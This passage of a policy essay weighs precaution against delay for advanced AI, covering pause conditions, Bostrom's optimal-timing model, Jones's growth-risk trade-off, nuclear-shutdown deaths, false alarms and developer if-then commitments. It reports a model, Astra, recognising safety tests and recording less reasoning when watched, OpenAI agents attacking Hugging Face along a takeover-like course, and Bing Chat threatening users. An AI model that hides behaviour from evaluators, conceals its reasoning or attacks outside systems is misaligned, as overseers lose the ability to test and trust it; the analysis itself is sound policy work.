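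The pause still needs a condition for ending. After waiting one period, the company should launch only if the chance of disaster has fallen below one in eleven, or about 9 percent. If no research could lower the risk that far, the pause would amount to a ban.

Irving thinks research could help. He told Reed that developers could use even a pause of a few months to move staff and computing power to safety work, and to adopt safer training methods that would otherwise be too slow. Resolution, the nonprofit where he is chief scientist, plans to study mathematical models and scaled-down experiments that reproduce the problems expected in AI systems above human level. If researchers proved that a popular method fails under certain conditions, developers could drop it. But these models and experiments may leave out whatever matters most, so the research could also give false reassurance.

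Tests on the most capable models can miss dangerous behaviour because the models can sometimes recognise a test. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found OpenAI's model Astra could do this about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. More tests would help if a dangerous model misbehaved whenever it failed to recognise a test, but they would help much less if it behaved well whenever it detected any sign that it might be in one. In the two-period example, a test that caught only half of dangerous systems would make waiting worth 40, half as much as launching now.

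Some evidence does arrive early. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, they followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. In his view, the main things missing were an ambition to take over completely and a tendency to see people as obstacles. These are large differences, so the attack shows that agents can carry out some of the steps of a takeover, but not whether they would ever attempt the rest.

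Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later when it matters most. This option-value argument does not depend on decisive evidence arriving soon. People would use the time to develop the means to stop, as in the version of the example where the company could withdraw a dangerous technology early. Anthropic similarly said in a June 2026 blog post that the world should have the option to slow or pause dangerous work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). People would give up much less by preparing this option than by pausing. But the option is worth having only if people would recognise when to use it, and Irving's argument gives some reason to doubt that they would.

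### Delays that close off options

Waiting can also remove choices. People might die during a delay for lack of a cure, and development might never restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress in AI depends on investment, which depends on momentum. If a pause broke the momentum, investors might leave and be hard to win back. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

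Suppose that, in the two-period example, a company that waits might never be able to launch. Waiting to learn the truth then remains the better choice only if the chance of that happening is below one in nine, or about 11 percent.

Nuclear power shows that a slowdown can last a long time. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s because of accidents, high costs and weak demand. Yet the knowledge survived, other countries kept building, and the United States eventually started again.

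Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks the fear of a permanent stop is mistaken. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to the fear of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. She seems right about permanent loss, since the research is public and many companies and states want the technology. Her argument applies less to a delay of 20 or 30 years, which could outlast the reasons for it.

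A delay could also drag on because people never feel they know enough. *The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe, 2019) describes a range of options from using a technology immediately to never using it, with longer and longer periods of study in between. Each period requires spending on research, gives up benefits and includes any dangers that the research creates. If the feared harm is the end of everything, no sacrifice seems too great, and the study never stops. For instance, if the disaster in the two-period example meant a loss of a million instead of 1,000, cutting its probability by one in a thousand would be worth 1,000, far more than the 90 lost by waiting one period.

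Munthe explores one solution, which is to find an option that is good enough, so that people can stop studying the riskier ones. For AI, this might mean continuing to use existing models. Irving told Reed that the economy has barely begun to absorb these models, and that people would keep finding new uses for them even if training stopped for ten years, though he accepts that stopping would mean giving something up.

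The design of a pause affects how easily people can end it. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a halt of perhaps ten years to the training of frontier models. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of them explain that factories would stop making chips that can train such models and make only chips that run existing ones. The older training chips would gradually go out of use, so a country could not easily cheat. But training would also be hard to restart if research showed after three years that a method was safe.

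The proposal partly allows for this. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, which some of the researchers wrote for Mint, suggests that states might set up internationally governed scientific preserves for chips that can train AI. Researchers there could perhaps keep learning while everyone else waited. A shorter pause that left the chips in place would be easier to end, but any country that changed its mind could also resume the race almost at once.

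## What caution costs

Delay can kill people too. If a regulator holds back a good drug for a year, some patients die who would have recovered, although nobody can usually say which ones. When a regulator approves a bad drug, the people it harms can be identified, and they or their families can sue. Critics of precaution think this difference makes governments too cautious, and they fear the same mistake with AI on a much larger scale.

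### The proactionary principle

In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed the *proactionary principle* as a rival to the precautionary principle. More considers the freedom to innovate vital to humanity, so he puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. Under his principle, they must judge the danger by the available science, not public fear, and count the opportunities people would lose as well as the direct costs. The restriction must also be in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. More wants people to deal with known threats before hypothetical ones.

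The Wingspread statement required a factory to show that a new dye was safe, while More's principle would require the government to show that the dye was dangerous enough to justify giving up its benefits.

More's claim that lost benefits count as harms is hard to deny. Someone who dies of a disease that a delayed cure would have ended has lost as much as someone who dies in an accident. Many supporters of precaution accept this, and Steel's consistency test already allows for it if the government's safety target includes deaths from disease. More's preference for known threats is less convincing, because a new danger is always hypothetical at first. Regulators who followed this rule would have left asbestos alone until the deaths were beyond dispute.

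In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), the sociologist Steve Fuller and the lawyer Veronika Lipińska treat risk-taking as central to being human. They want the state to encourage people to join risky experiments and to compensate those who are harmed. This is a reasonable bargain for a volunteer in a drug trial, but it can't cover extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the compensation.

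More's own principle requires restrictions to be proportionate, so it would allow a severe restriction on AI if the danger were large and probable enough. Anyone applying the principle therefore has to estimate what would be lost by a delay and compare that loss with the danger.

### Bostrom's threshold

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) attempts this comparison. His earlier argument for prioritizing extinction risk relied on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but here he takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas people who decline superintelligence will still die of something, as about 170,000 people do every day.

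In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, medicine stops ageing, and everyone's yearly chance of death is about 0.07 percent, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's today. At that rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

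If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97.1%

If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33.3 percent. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the limit would rise to 66.7 percent for 60 years and 98.6 percent for 1,400.

The 97 percent figure is less informative than it looks. A launch with a 90 percent risk of killing everybody at once still gives people an average of 140 more years. Bostrom says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy, and he then asks when people should launch, since they could wait and make the system safer.

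### How long people should wait

In the next version, people have a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year until the launch, so without a launch they would still live another 40 years on average. Researchers remove a fixed share of the remaining risk every year. At 10 percent progress, a risk of 50 percent falls to 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. This table shows some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where "none" means that people should launch at once.

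| Risk if launched now | 1% progress a year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 6.8 months | 8.2 months |
| 20% | None | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

The paper prints 14.3 years in place of 31.4, apparently by mistake, because its own formula gives the higher figure.

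That formula amounts to a simple rule. People should wait until the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.0007), and r is the speed of safety progress, which is about 0.105 when researchers remove 10 percent of the risk each year. With these values, it is better to keep waiting until the risk falls to 18.6 percent. When the risk is 50 percent, a year of research removes five percentage points, which clearly outweighs the deaths in that year. Below 18.6 percent, a year of research removes less than two points, which no longer outweighs the deaths.

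Very fast and very slow progress in reducing the risk both favour an early launch. If researchers remove 90 percent of the remaining risk every year, people should wait until it falls to about 1 percent, which takes only a year or two. If researchers remove only 1 percent a year, waiting achieves so little that people should launch as soon as the risk is below about 69 percent, so with an initial risk of 50 percent they should launch immediately. Delays are longest when progress is neither very fast nor very slow, or when it is slow and the initial risk is very high.

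This means that the worse researchers are at making AI safe, the more danger people should accept. That follows from the assumptions, since living people gain nothing from a safe system that arrives after their deaths. But many readers will probably take it as a reason to doubt the assumptions.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. He first discounts later years of life by 3 percent a year, so a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. Next, he keeps the discount and assumes that life after the launch is twice as good. Finally, he supposes that people value each extra year a little less than the one before, and takes the size of this decline from studies in health economics.

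| Assumptions | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | None | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good afterwards | None | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with each extra year worth less | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

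Discounting lengthens the delays because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future, whereas an early death takes away the years people value most. If life is better after the launch, the delays become shorter again. Under the last set of assumptions, people who start with a risk of 20 percent or more and make 10 percent progress a year should still launch when the risk is between about 18 and 22 percent.

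With a 50 percent risk and 1 percent progress, people should wait either 29 years or not at all, depending on how they value a year of life in the distant future and how good they expect it to be.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects a burst of progress on safety when the first system capable of superintelligence exists but is not yet widely used, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. In several of his scenarios, they remove risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months, 25 percent for the following year, and 5 percent for five years after that.

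A short pause at this stage is therefore worth more than a long one earlier. If the system is five years away and researchers make 5 percent progress a year until then, people who start with a 20 percent risk should pause for about nine months once they have it, or for 1.3 years if they start with a 50 percent risk.

If people can also speed up development, doing so is often better, according to Bostrom's calculations. He summarises the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach the capability quickly, then be ready to slow down before using it widely. In the example with a 50 percent risk, they should skip the five years of waiting and then pause for the same 1.3 years. They would launch five years sooner, but at a risk of about 26 percent instead of 20 percent.

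The advice relies on the burst of safety progress, for which nobody has direct evidence. Irving expects something close to the opposite, that safety methods will start to fail when systems become better than the people supervising them. The advice also assumes that a developer who moved quickly at first would then be free to pause, but Bostrom notes that nobody is clearly ahead now and that any lead is only a few months.

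He also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Like the option to wait in the two-period example, the tests are valuable because people can act on the results. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to about 3 years and lower the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people no longer delay systems that keep passing.

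### Objections to the model

The most common objection is that the model counts only people already alive. An alchemist's gamble in 1400 with a 4 percent chance of making an elixir of life and a 96 percent chance of killing everyone would have passed the simple test. Most people today are probably glad that nobody took it.

In reply to critics, Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth working out separately. He added elsewhere that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in future millennia. This is true, but caring less about later generations is different from not caring whether they exist.

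Even a modest concern for later generations makes the best launch date much later. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best date for people alive today is 9.4 years away and gives them about 910 more years of life on average. If they would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to about 6 percent.

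Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a gamble with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and lets the rest live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that plan monstrous. Yet it seems better than the gamble in one respect, because the survivors could rebuild, so anyone who rejects the plan should apparently reject the gamble too.

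Bostrom answered that the simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the second plan would leave people with very unequal lives. His points about the model and equality are fair. But the distinction between killing and letting technology advance is less help to a developer that launches a system it believes will probably kill everyone.

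The comparison with surgery is also open to Jonas's objection that patients may gamble with their own lives but nobody may gamble with everyone else's. Bostrom replied that one can study a trade-off without saying who should make the decision. That is true, but people who face different odds would decide differently. In the version with 10 percent progress, someone with eight years left to live should accept a launch at a risk of about 54 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to about 13 percent. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, who include the old and the sick, favours an earlier launch.

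Critics also complain that Bostrom barely examines the chance of longer lives without superintelligence. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90 percent, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Suppose better medicine only doubled people's remaining years from 40 to 80. For a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay would then rise from 9.4 to about 15 years, and people should launch at a risk of 10 percent instead of 19. Bostrom answered that progress against ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason to pause late rather than early. He agreed that work on longevity would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile.

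Another reason the model probably overestimates the harm of a short delay is that it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which would kill 22 percent of living people within a decade. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or less than 1 percent of humanity. Most people are young and still have 40 years to live, so few would die during a ten-year delay. With a death rate of 1 percent, the best delay in the same example rises from 9.4 to about 17 years, and the risk at launch falls to about 8 percent.

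Finally, the model omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under the small elite that Kaczynski described, and it assumes that everyone would get the longer life. These objections suggest that even people who care mainly about the living should wait longer than Bostrom's main tables imply, though they don't show that delay is harmless.

### Trading growth against risk

Bostrom's case relies on longer lives, but an economist might expect AI to bring mostly higher incomes. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked how much risk of extinction higher incomes would justify. In his basic model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can run the AI for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep the higher consumption.

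At the start, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. In the first year, people gain 10 percent of a year's consumption but face a 1 percent chance of losing a year of life, an expected loss of about 6 percent of a year's consumption. They should carry on until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the expected loss also reaches 10 percent.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. Richer people have more to lose by dying, and more income does less for them. If every doubling of income does them the same amount of good, the value of life takes 40 years to rise from six to ten. By then they are about 55 times richer and have taken a 33 percent chance of extinction. If each doubling does half as much good as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they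 are 57 percent richer and have taken a risk of about 4.4 percent.

Jones found that people should accept a much higher risk of extinction from AI if it also lowers mortality. If AI cut the yearly chance of death from 1 to 0.5 percent, and people discounted the future by 1 percent a year, the value of their remaining lives would rise by a third. That would justify a one-time extinction risk of up to 25 percent, even if their incomes never grew.

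The economic case for hurrying is fairly weak unless people greatly value becoming many times richer. The medical case is stronger, but it depends on AI extending lives by a lot, which nobody has seen it do. A company that justifies its speed by promising cures should probably be able to say which cures it expects and why a system with less dangerous abilities could not produce them.

### Deaths after nuclear plants closed

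These models estimate the value of benefits that nobody has yet received. For an existing technology, researchers can sometimes measure what people lost when a government became more cautious. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its nuclear reactors, and Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity over the following years.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines Japan's shutdown of its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident. Power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels and raised their prices, by as much as 38 percent in some regions. The paper compares regions, since prices rose more in those that had relied more on nuclear power. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather.

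*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that higher electricity prices after Japan's nuclear shutdown caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the country's 21 largest cities, home to about 28 percent of the population. The paper compared this with roughly 1,230 deaths from the evacuation around the Fukushima plant. The evacuation was itself a precaution against radiation, so precaution contributed to both death tolls. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that more people also died on very hot days because they used less air conditioning after the government asked them to save electricity.

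Germany's nuclear phase-out did harm mainly through air pollution. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) trained a statistical model on hourly power plant records to estimate how plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. Using earlier research on air pollution and health, they estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, far above their highest estimate of the savings from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste. The later published version gave a lower total but still attributed most of it to deaths from pollution.

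Both studies compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The German figure also depends on an estimate of how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes. Still, only a large error would reverse the conclusion that closing working reactors and burning coal instead did public health more harm than good.

Much of the damage depended on what replaced nuclear power. Germany would have avoided many of the deaths by closing coal plants first, and Japan could have protected poor households from the price rises. A government that restricts AI should likewise ask what people will use instead, such as an older system, a human doctor or a model from a less careful country. It would have much less evidence than the economists did. After decades of running reactors, people knew roughly how much electricity they would lose and had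 some record of accidents, but nobody has comparable figures for superintelligence.

### The record of false alarms

Critics of precaution often cite nuclear closures, but these may not be typical. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked at a wider range of cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the scientific and policy literature and interviewed specialists to find cases that someone had called a false alarm, meaning that regulators had acted against a danger that was minor or did not exist. They found 88 cases and examined the evidence for each.

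They accepted only four cases as genuine false alarms: a fungal disease of American maize, the American swine flu programme of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, and the fear that irradiated food would harm consumers. In many of the others, the danger had turned out to be real or scientists still disputed it. In some, regulators had never acted. The rest included cases where critics had defined the danger too narrowly, or where a precaution had replaced one risk with another.

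Acting on a false alarm can do harm. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccine seems to have caused Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can lead to paralysis, in about one in 100,000 of them. The false alarm over saccharin did less damage. After the sweetener caused bladder tumours in rats, American regulators proposed a ban, but Congress blocked it and required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that the tumours came from a process that does not occur in humans.

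Hansen and colleagues confirmed four of 88 alleged false alarms and concluded that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution. Their review does weaken the claim that regulators constantly respond to imaginary dangers, since critics had every reason to put forward their best examples. But the 88 were cases that people had complained about, not a sample of all precautions, so the review doesn't show how often precautions go wrong. Nor can anyone list the inventions that people never tried because of a rule.

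The definition of a false alarm also leaves out overreaction to a real danger, which may be the more common mistake. Nuclear accidents do happen, so Germany's closure of its nuclear plants would not count as a false alarm, however many people the resulting coal smoke killed. Someone who opposes a ban on AI can accept the whole review and still argue that the ban would cause more harm than it prevented.

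The record is also of limited use for AI because most of the cases concern chemicals, foods and diseases. Wrongly banning a sweetener does little harm, because people can use sugar. If AI could do even a tenth of what its developers promise, a false alarm about it would do far more harm than any of the four, though a missed warning could be worse still.

### Safety measures that may backfire

Besides making people give up benefits, a precaution can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Bostrom lists many ways a pause might do this. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. If it exempts national security, the work may move to the armed forces, where fewer people can check it. If computer chips and methods keep improving while training stops, development may leap ahead when the pause ends, leaving people less time to adapt. He calls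 such failures "quite plausible" but does not estimate how likely they are. He also mentions that even an unsuccessful call for a pause might bring in more money for safety research.

A stronger argument targets safety work itself. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not stop her from falling, but it will help her to climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

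1. A safety failure will occur at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures will make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.
5. People should therefore not provide the safety measures.

The paper counts any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths as a failure. Its argument does not apply to sterile surgical instruments or door locks, because these do not help a danger to grow. It presents its conclusion as a puzzle and leaves readers to say which premise is false.

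If a failure next year would kill 10,000 people, and the damage doubles with every year of progress, a failure four years later would kill 160,000. A measure that only delays the failure by those four years multiplies the deaths by 16. But if the measure also gives people a chance to avoid failure altogether, it lowers the expected number of deaths as long as the chance of the later failure is below one in 16.

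Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become so reliable, for three reasons. First, safety depends on fallible people and devices, such as the officials who write the rules and the switches that cut the power. Second, perfect safety requires increasingly precise control, while a powerful system can do damage almost at random. Third, even if protection improves as fast as the capacity for harm, the capacity for harm will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happens, the worse the results will be.

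These are good reasons to expect some failures, but the first premise requires failure to be certain or nearly certain. A danger can persist without ever leading to disaster. If the chance of failure is 2 percent in the first year and falls by a tenth each year after that, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 18 percent. Failure is certain only if the yearly chance does not shrink too quickly, and the three reasons do not establish this.

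The second premise also has a limit. The paper concedes in a footnote that once a climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, climbing higher may make no difference. If today's AI systems could already cause the worst possible outcome, precautions could not make a failure any worse, although the paper holds that AI might do things worse than killing everyone.

The comparison with the climber also assumes that developers would stop after an early disaster. A climber who breaks her ankle at four feet is saved from a worse fall because she goes home, but developers might carry on. In that case, withholding safety measures would add an early disaster without preventing the later one. The paper discusses a similar problem with a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If nobody can stop the last two attacks, saving the village means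 that the first successful attack is a larger one, but saving it is still obviously right. The authors reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and that an early disaster might lead people to take more care.

A small disaster might frighten people into taking more care, but this argument depends on people learning from the disaster, and its proponents are sceptical about such learning when an opponent appeals to it. It would also mean letting thousands of people die in the hope of frightening the rest. Vredenburgh's objection to waiting for an accident applies here at least as strongly.

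The third premise is true of only some safety measures. A method that makes a model polite enough to sell, without making it less likely to escape control, may work like chalk, since the income pays for a more powerful model. A test that reveals dangerous behaviour in a weak system reduces the danger, because people find the fault while it can still do little damage. The paper also mentions handles fixed to the rock, which would make the climb easier but give the climber something to grab as she fell, and accepts that they could be a great idea.

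The argument doesn't count against limiting how powerful AI becomes either. Cappelen and colleagues say that people who accept it might favour banning some kinds of AI research or restricting hardware. A developer who offers a new safety technique as a reason to build a more powerful system should therefore have to show that the technique reduces the danger by more than the added power increases it.

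## Measures taken before proof: thresholds, burden of proof and pauses

By late 2026, developers had introduced some precautionary measures against advanced AI, legislators had adopted a few more, and campaigners wanted much stronger ones. The measures differ in what triggers them, who has to prove what, and how easily people could undo them if the danger turned out to be small.

### The evidence dilemma

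AI systems gain new abilities within months, but researchers need much longer to find out how those abilities affect society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting choice the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may impose ineffective or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious danger. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no policies.

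This is Collingridge's dilemma over a shorter period. The report used evidence published before December 2025 and judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities to escape everyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People regained control, so the judgement may still be right, but by that summer officials who relied on the report had out-of-date information.

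In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments pursue "highly committal policy". They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the danger might do more harm than good. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047.

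Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that this standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Their argument has four steps:

1. The existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and a danger without precedent leaves no record.
2. A high standard of evidence therefore makes officials neglect some dangers, however large they are.
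3. Rules that make developers test, document and report would supply much of the missing evidence at little cost.
4. A lack of evidence is therefore a reason to pass such rules, not to delay them.

In early 2023, Microsoft's AI assistant Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies have a legal reason to keep quiet about dangers, because a lawyer can use an engineer's written warning against the company in court. If every developer had to document dangers, companies could no longer protect themselves by keeping quiet.

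The argument depends on a distinction between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and *process* rules, which limit how developers go about their work. For food companies, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a duty to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. They list 15 process rules that they think governments could adopt without settling how dangerous AI is, including registration of the largest models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had nine of these rules fully in place in February 2025, and the United Kingdom had one.

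They also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and that five of the 17 authors who asked for a high standard had industry ties the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and his co-authors asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policy. They also wanted incident reports and better testing, but did not say how regulators should act on either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request after his veto, counts modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harms. California then passed SB 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety plans and report incidents.

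Process rules seem well justified, because a mistaken one adds some paperwork and legislators can repeal it. But they help only with dangers that can be detected early. If Irving is right that the decisive evidence about very capable systems will come too late, better reporting will not produce it in time.

### Safeguards for dangers that nobody can rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter protections, which its policy calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These protections are meant for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but its testers could no longer rule it out, as they had for earlier models. The company therefore made the model harder to steal and added filters against questions about such weapons.

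OpenAI has two similar levels. "High" covers models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" covers models that could open new ones. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry without definite evidence that the agent had reached that level. It did the same for another model's cyberattack abilities in February 2026. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, and on 1 September it confirmed this.

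Here, developers added protection because they had failed to prove their models safe, whereas a manufacturer can usually keep selling a product until somebody proves it dangerous.

Developers will often be unable to rule out a danger, even when it does not exist. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives novices less than a 1 percent chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure, and all 50 volunteers who try a harmless substitute fail. If the true chance of success were 1 percent, all 50 would still fail about 60 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), so the result is weak evidence that the true chance is lower. About 300 volunteers would all have to fail before the developer could be 95 percent confident of that (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them, as Bengio and colleagues report.

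Whether this is a reasonable trigger depends on the cost of the remedy. Suppose misuse of a dangerous model would cause an expected loss of $10 billion, which either filters or cancelling the release would prevent. If the filters cost $20 million, they are worth having when the model has more than a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous. If cancelling the release costs $2 billion, that chance has to exceed 20 percent. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore a good enough reason to use the filters but not, by itself, to cancel the release.

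ASL-3 also passes Steel's test of consistency, since it is hard to see how a filter on questions about weapons could cause a catastrophe of its own. The filter does hinder some biologists doing legitimate work, but Anthropic called the step provisional, and a company can quickly loosen a filter that proves unnecessary. By contrast, a company cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and users can remove the safeguards more easily once they have them.

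This approach is weak because developers judge themselves. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way for anyone to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until its safeguards meet a set standard. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It began releasing the model on 3 September, two days after confirming that it was Critical. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. The decision to release it may have been correct, but OpenAI made that decision under a standard it had written itself, and it stood to profit from the release.

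### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a certain step if a model reaches a certain level of ability. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks, and many of the actions in these frameworks depend on such promises.

People who disagree about the future can still agree on an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a particular step if an AI model reaches a set threshold. Suppose the step would cost $5 billion. A sceptic who sees a 1 percent chance that any model will reach the threshold expects the promise to cost $50 million, while someone who thinks the chance is 60 percent gets a safeguard if a model does reach it.

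The promises vary a good deal, as these examples from the end of 2025 show.

| Developer | Trigger | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical: the model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm | Halt further development until safeguards meet a set standard |
| Meta | High risk | Do not release |
| Meta | Critical risk | Stop development |
| Amazon | The model could cause significant public harm if misused | No public release without suitable safeguards |
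| NVIDIA | Highest of five risk scores | Detailed assessment, which an independent committee must approve |
| xAI | Scores on public tests of dangerous abilities | Stronger safeguards for high-risk uses |

Most of these triggers leave room for argument. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power often set numerical limits on risk, but AI developers typically do not. Some developers instead consider only a model's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. The scope problem then recurs, because each company can call its own contribution small however much the total risk has grown. Each release also raises the baseline against which the next company measures its model.

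A company can also withdraw its promise, which is a more basic difficulty. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and rewrote its policy around published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning resembles the argument that if a cautious developer stops alone, less careful rivals will take the lead.

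A simple example shows when competition is a good reason not to pause. Suppose four companies each have an independent 2.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 9.6 percent. If one company stops and the others don't change, the total falls to about 7.3 percent. Stopping increases the total risk only if it makes the other three so much more reckless that each one's risk rises above about 3.3 percent. That could happen if the company that left had been setting safety standards the others copied, or if its customers moved to its rivals and their money helped the rivals go faster. A company that gives competition as its reason for not pausing should therefore explain why its presence makes its rivals safer. Without that explanation, the argument shows only that pausing alone would put the company at a disadvantage and leave some of the danger in place.

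The change also made the commitment depend on the company's position in the race. A lack of safeguards was enough to require a pause under the old pledge, but now the company's lead matters as well, and since leads are usually short, the condition for pausing may seldom hold. Anthropic was open about this, which was less misleading than keeping the pledge on paper while meaning to break it. But the episode supports those who want such commitments in law, because outsiders cannot rely on a promise that a company may rewrite when it becomes hard to keep.

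### Safety cases

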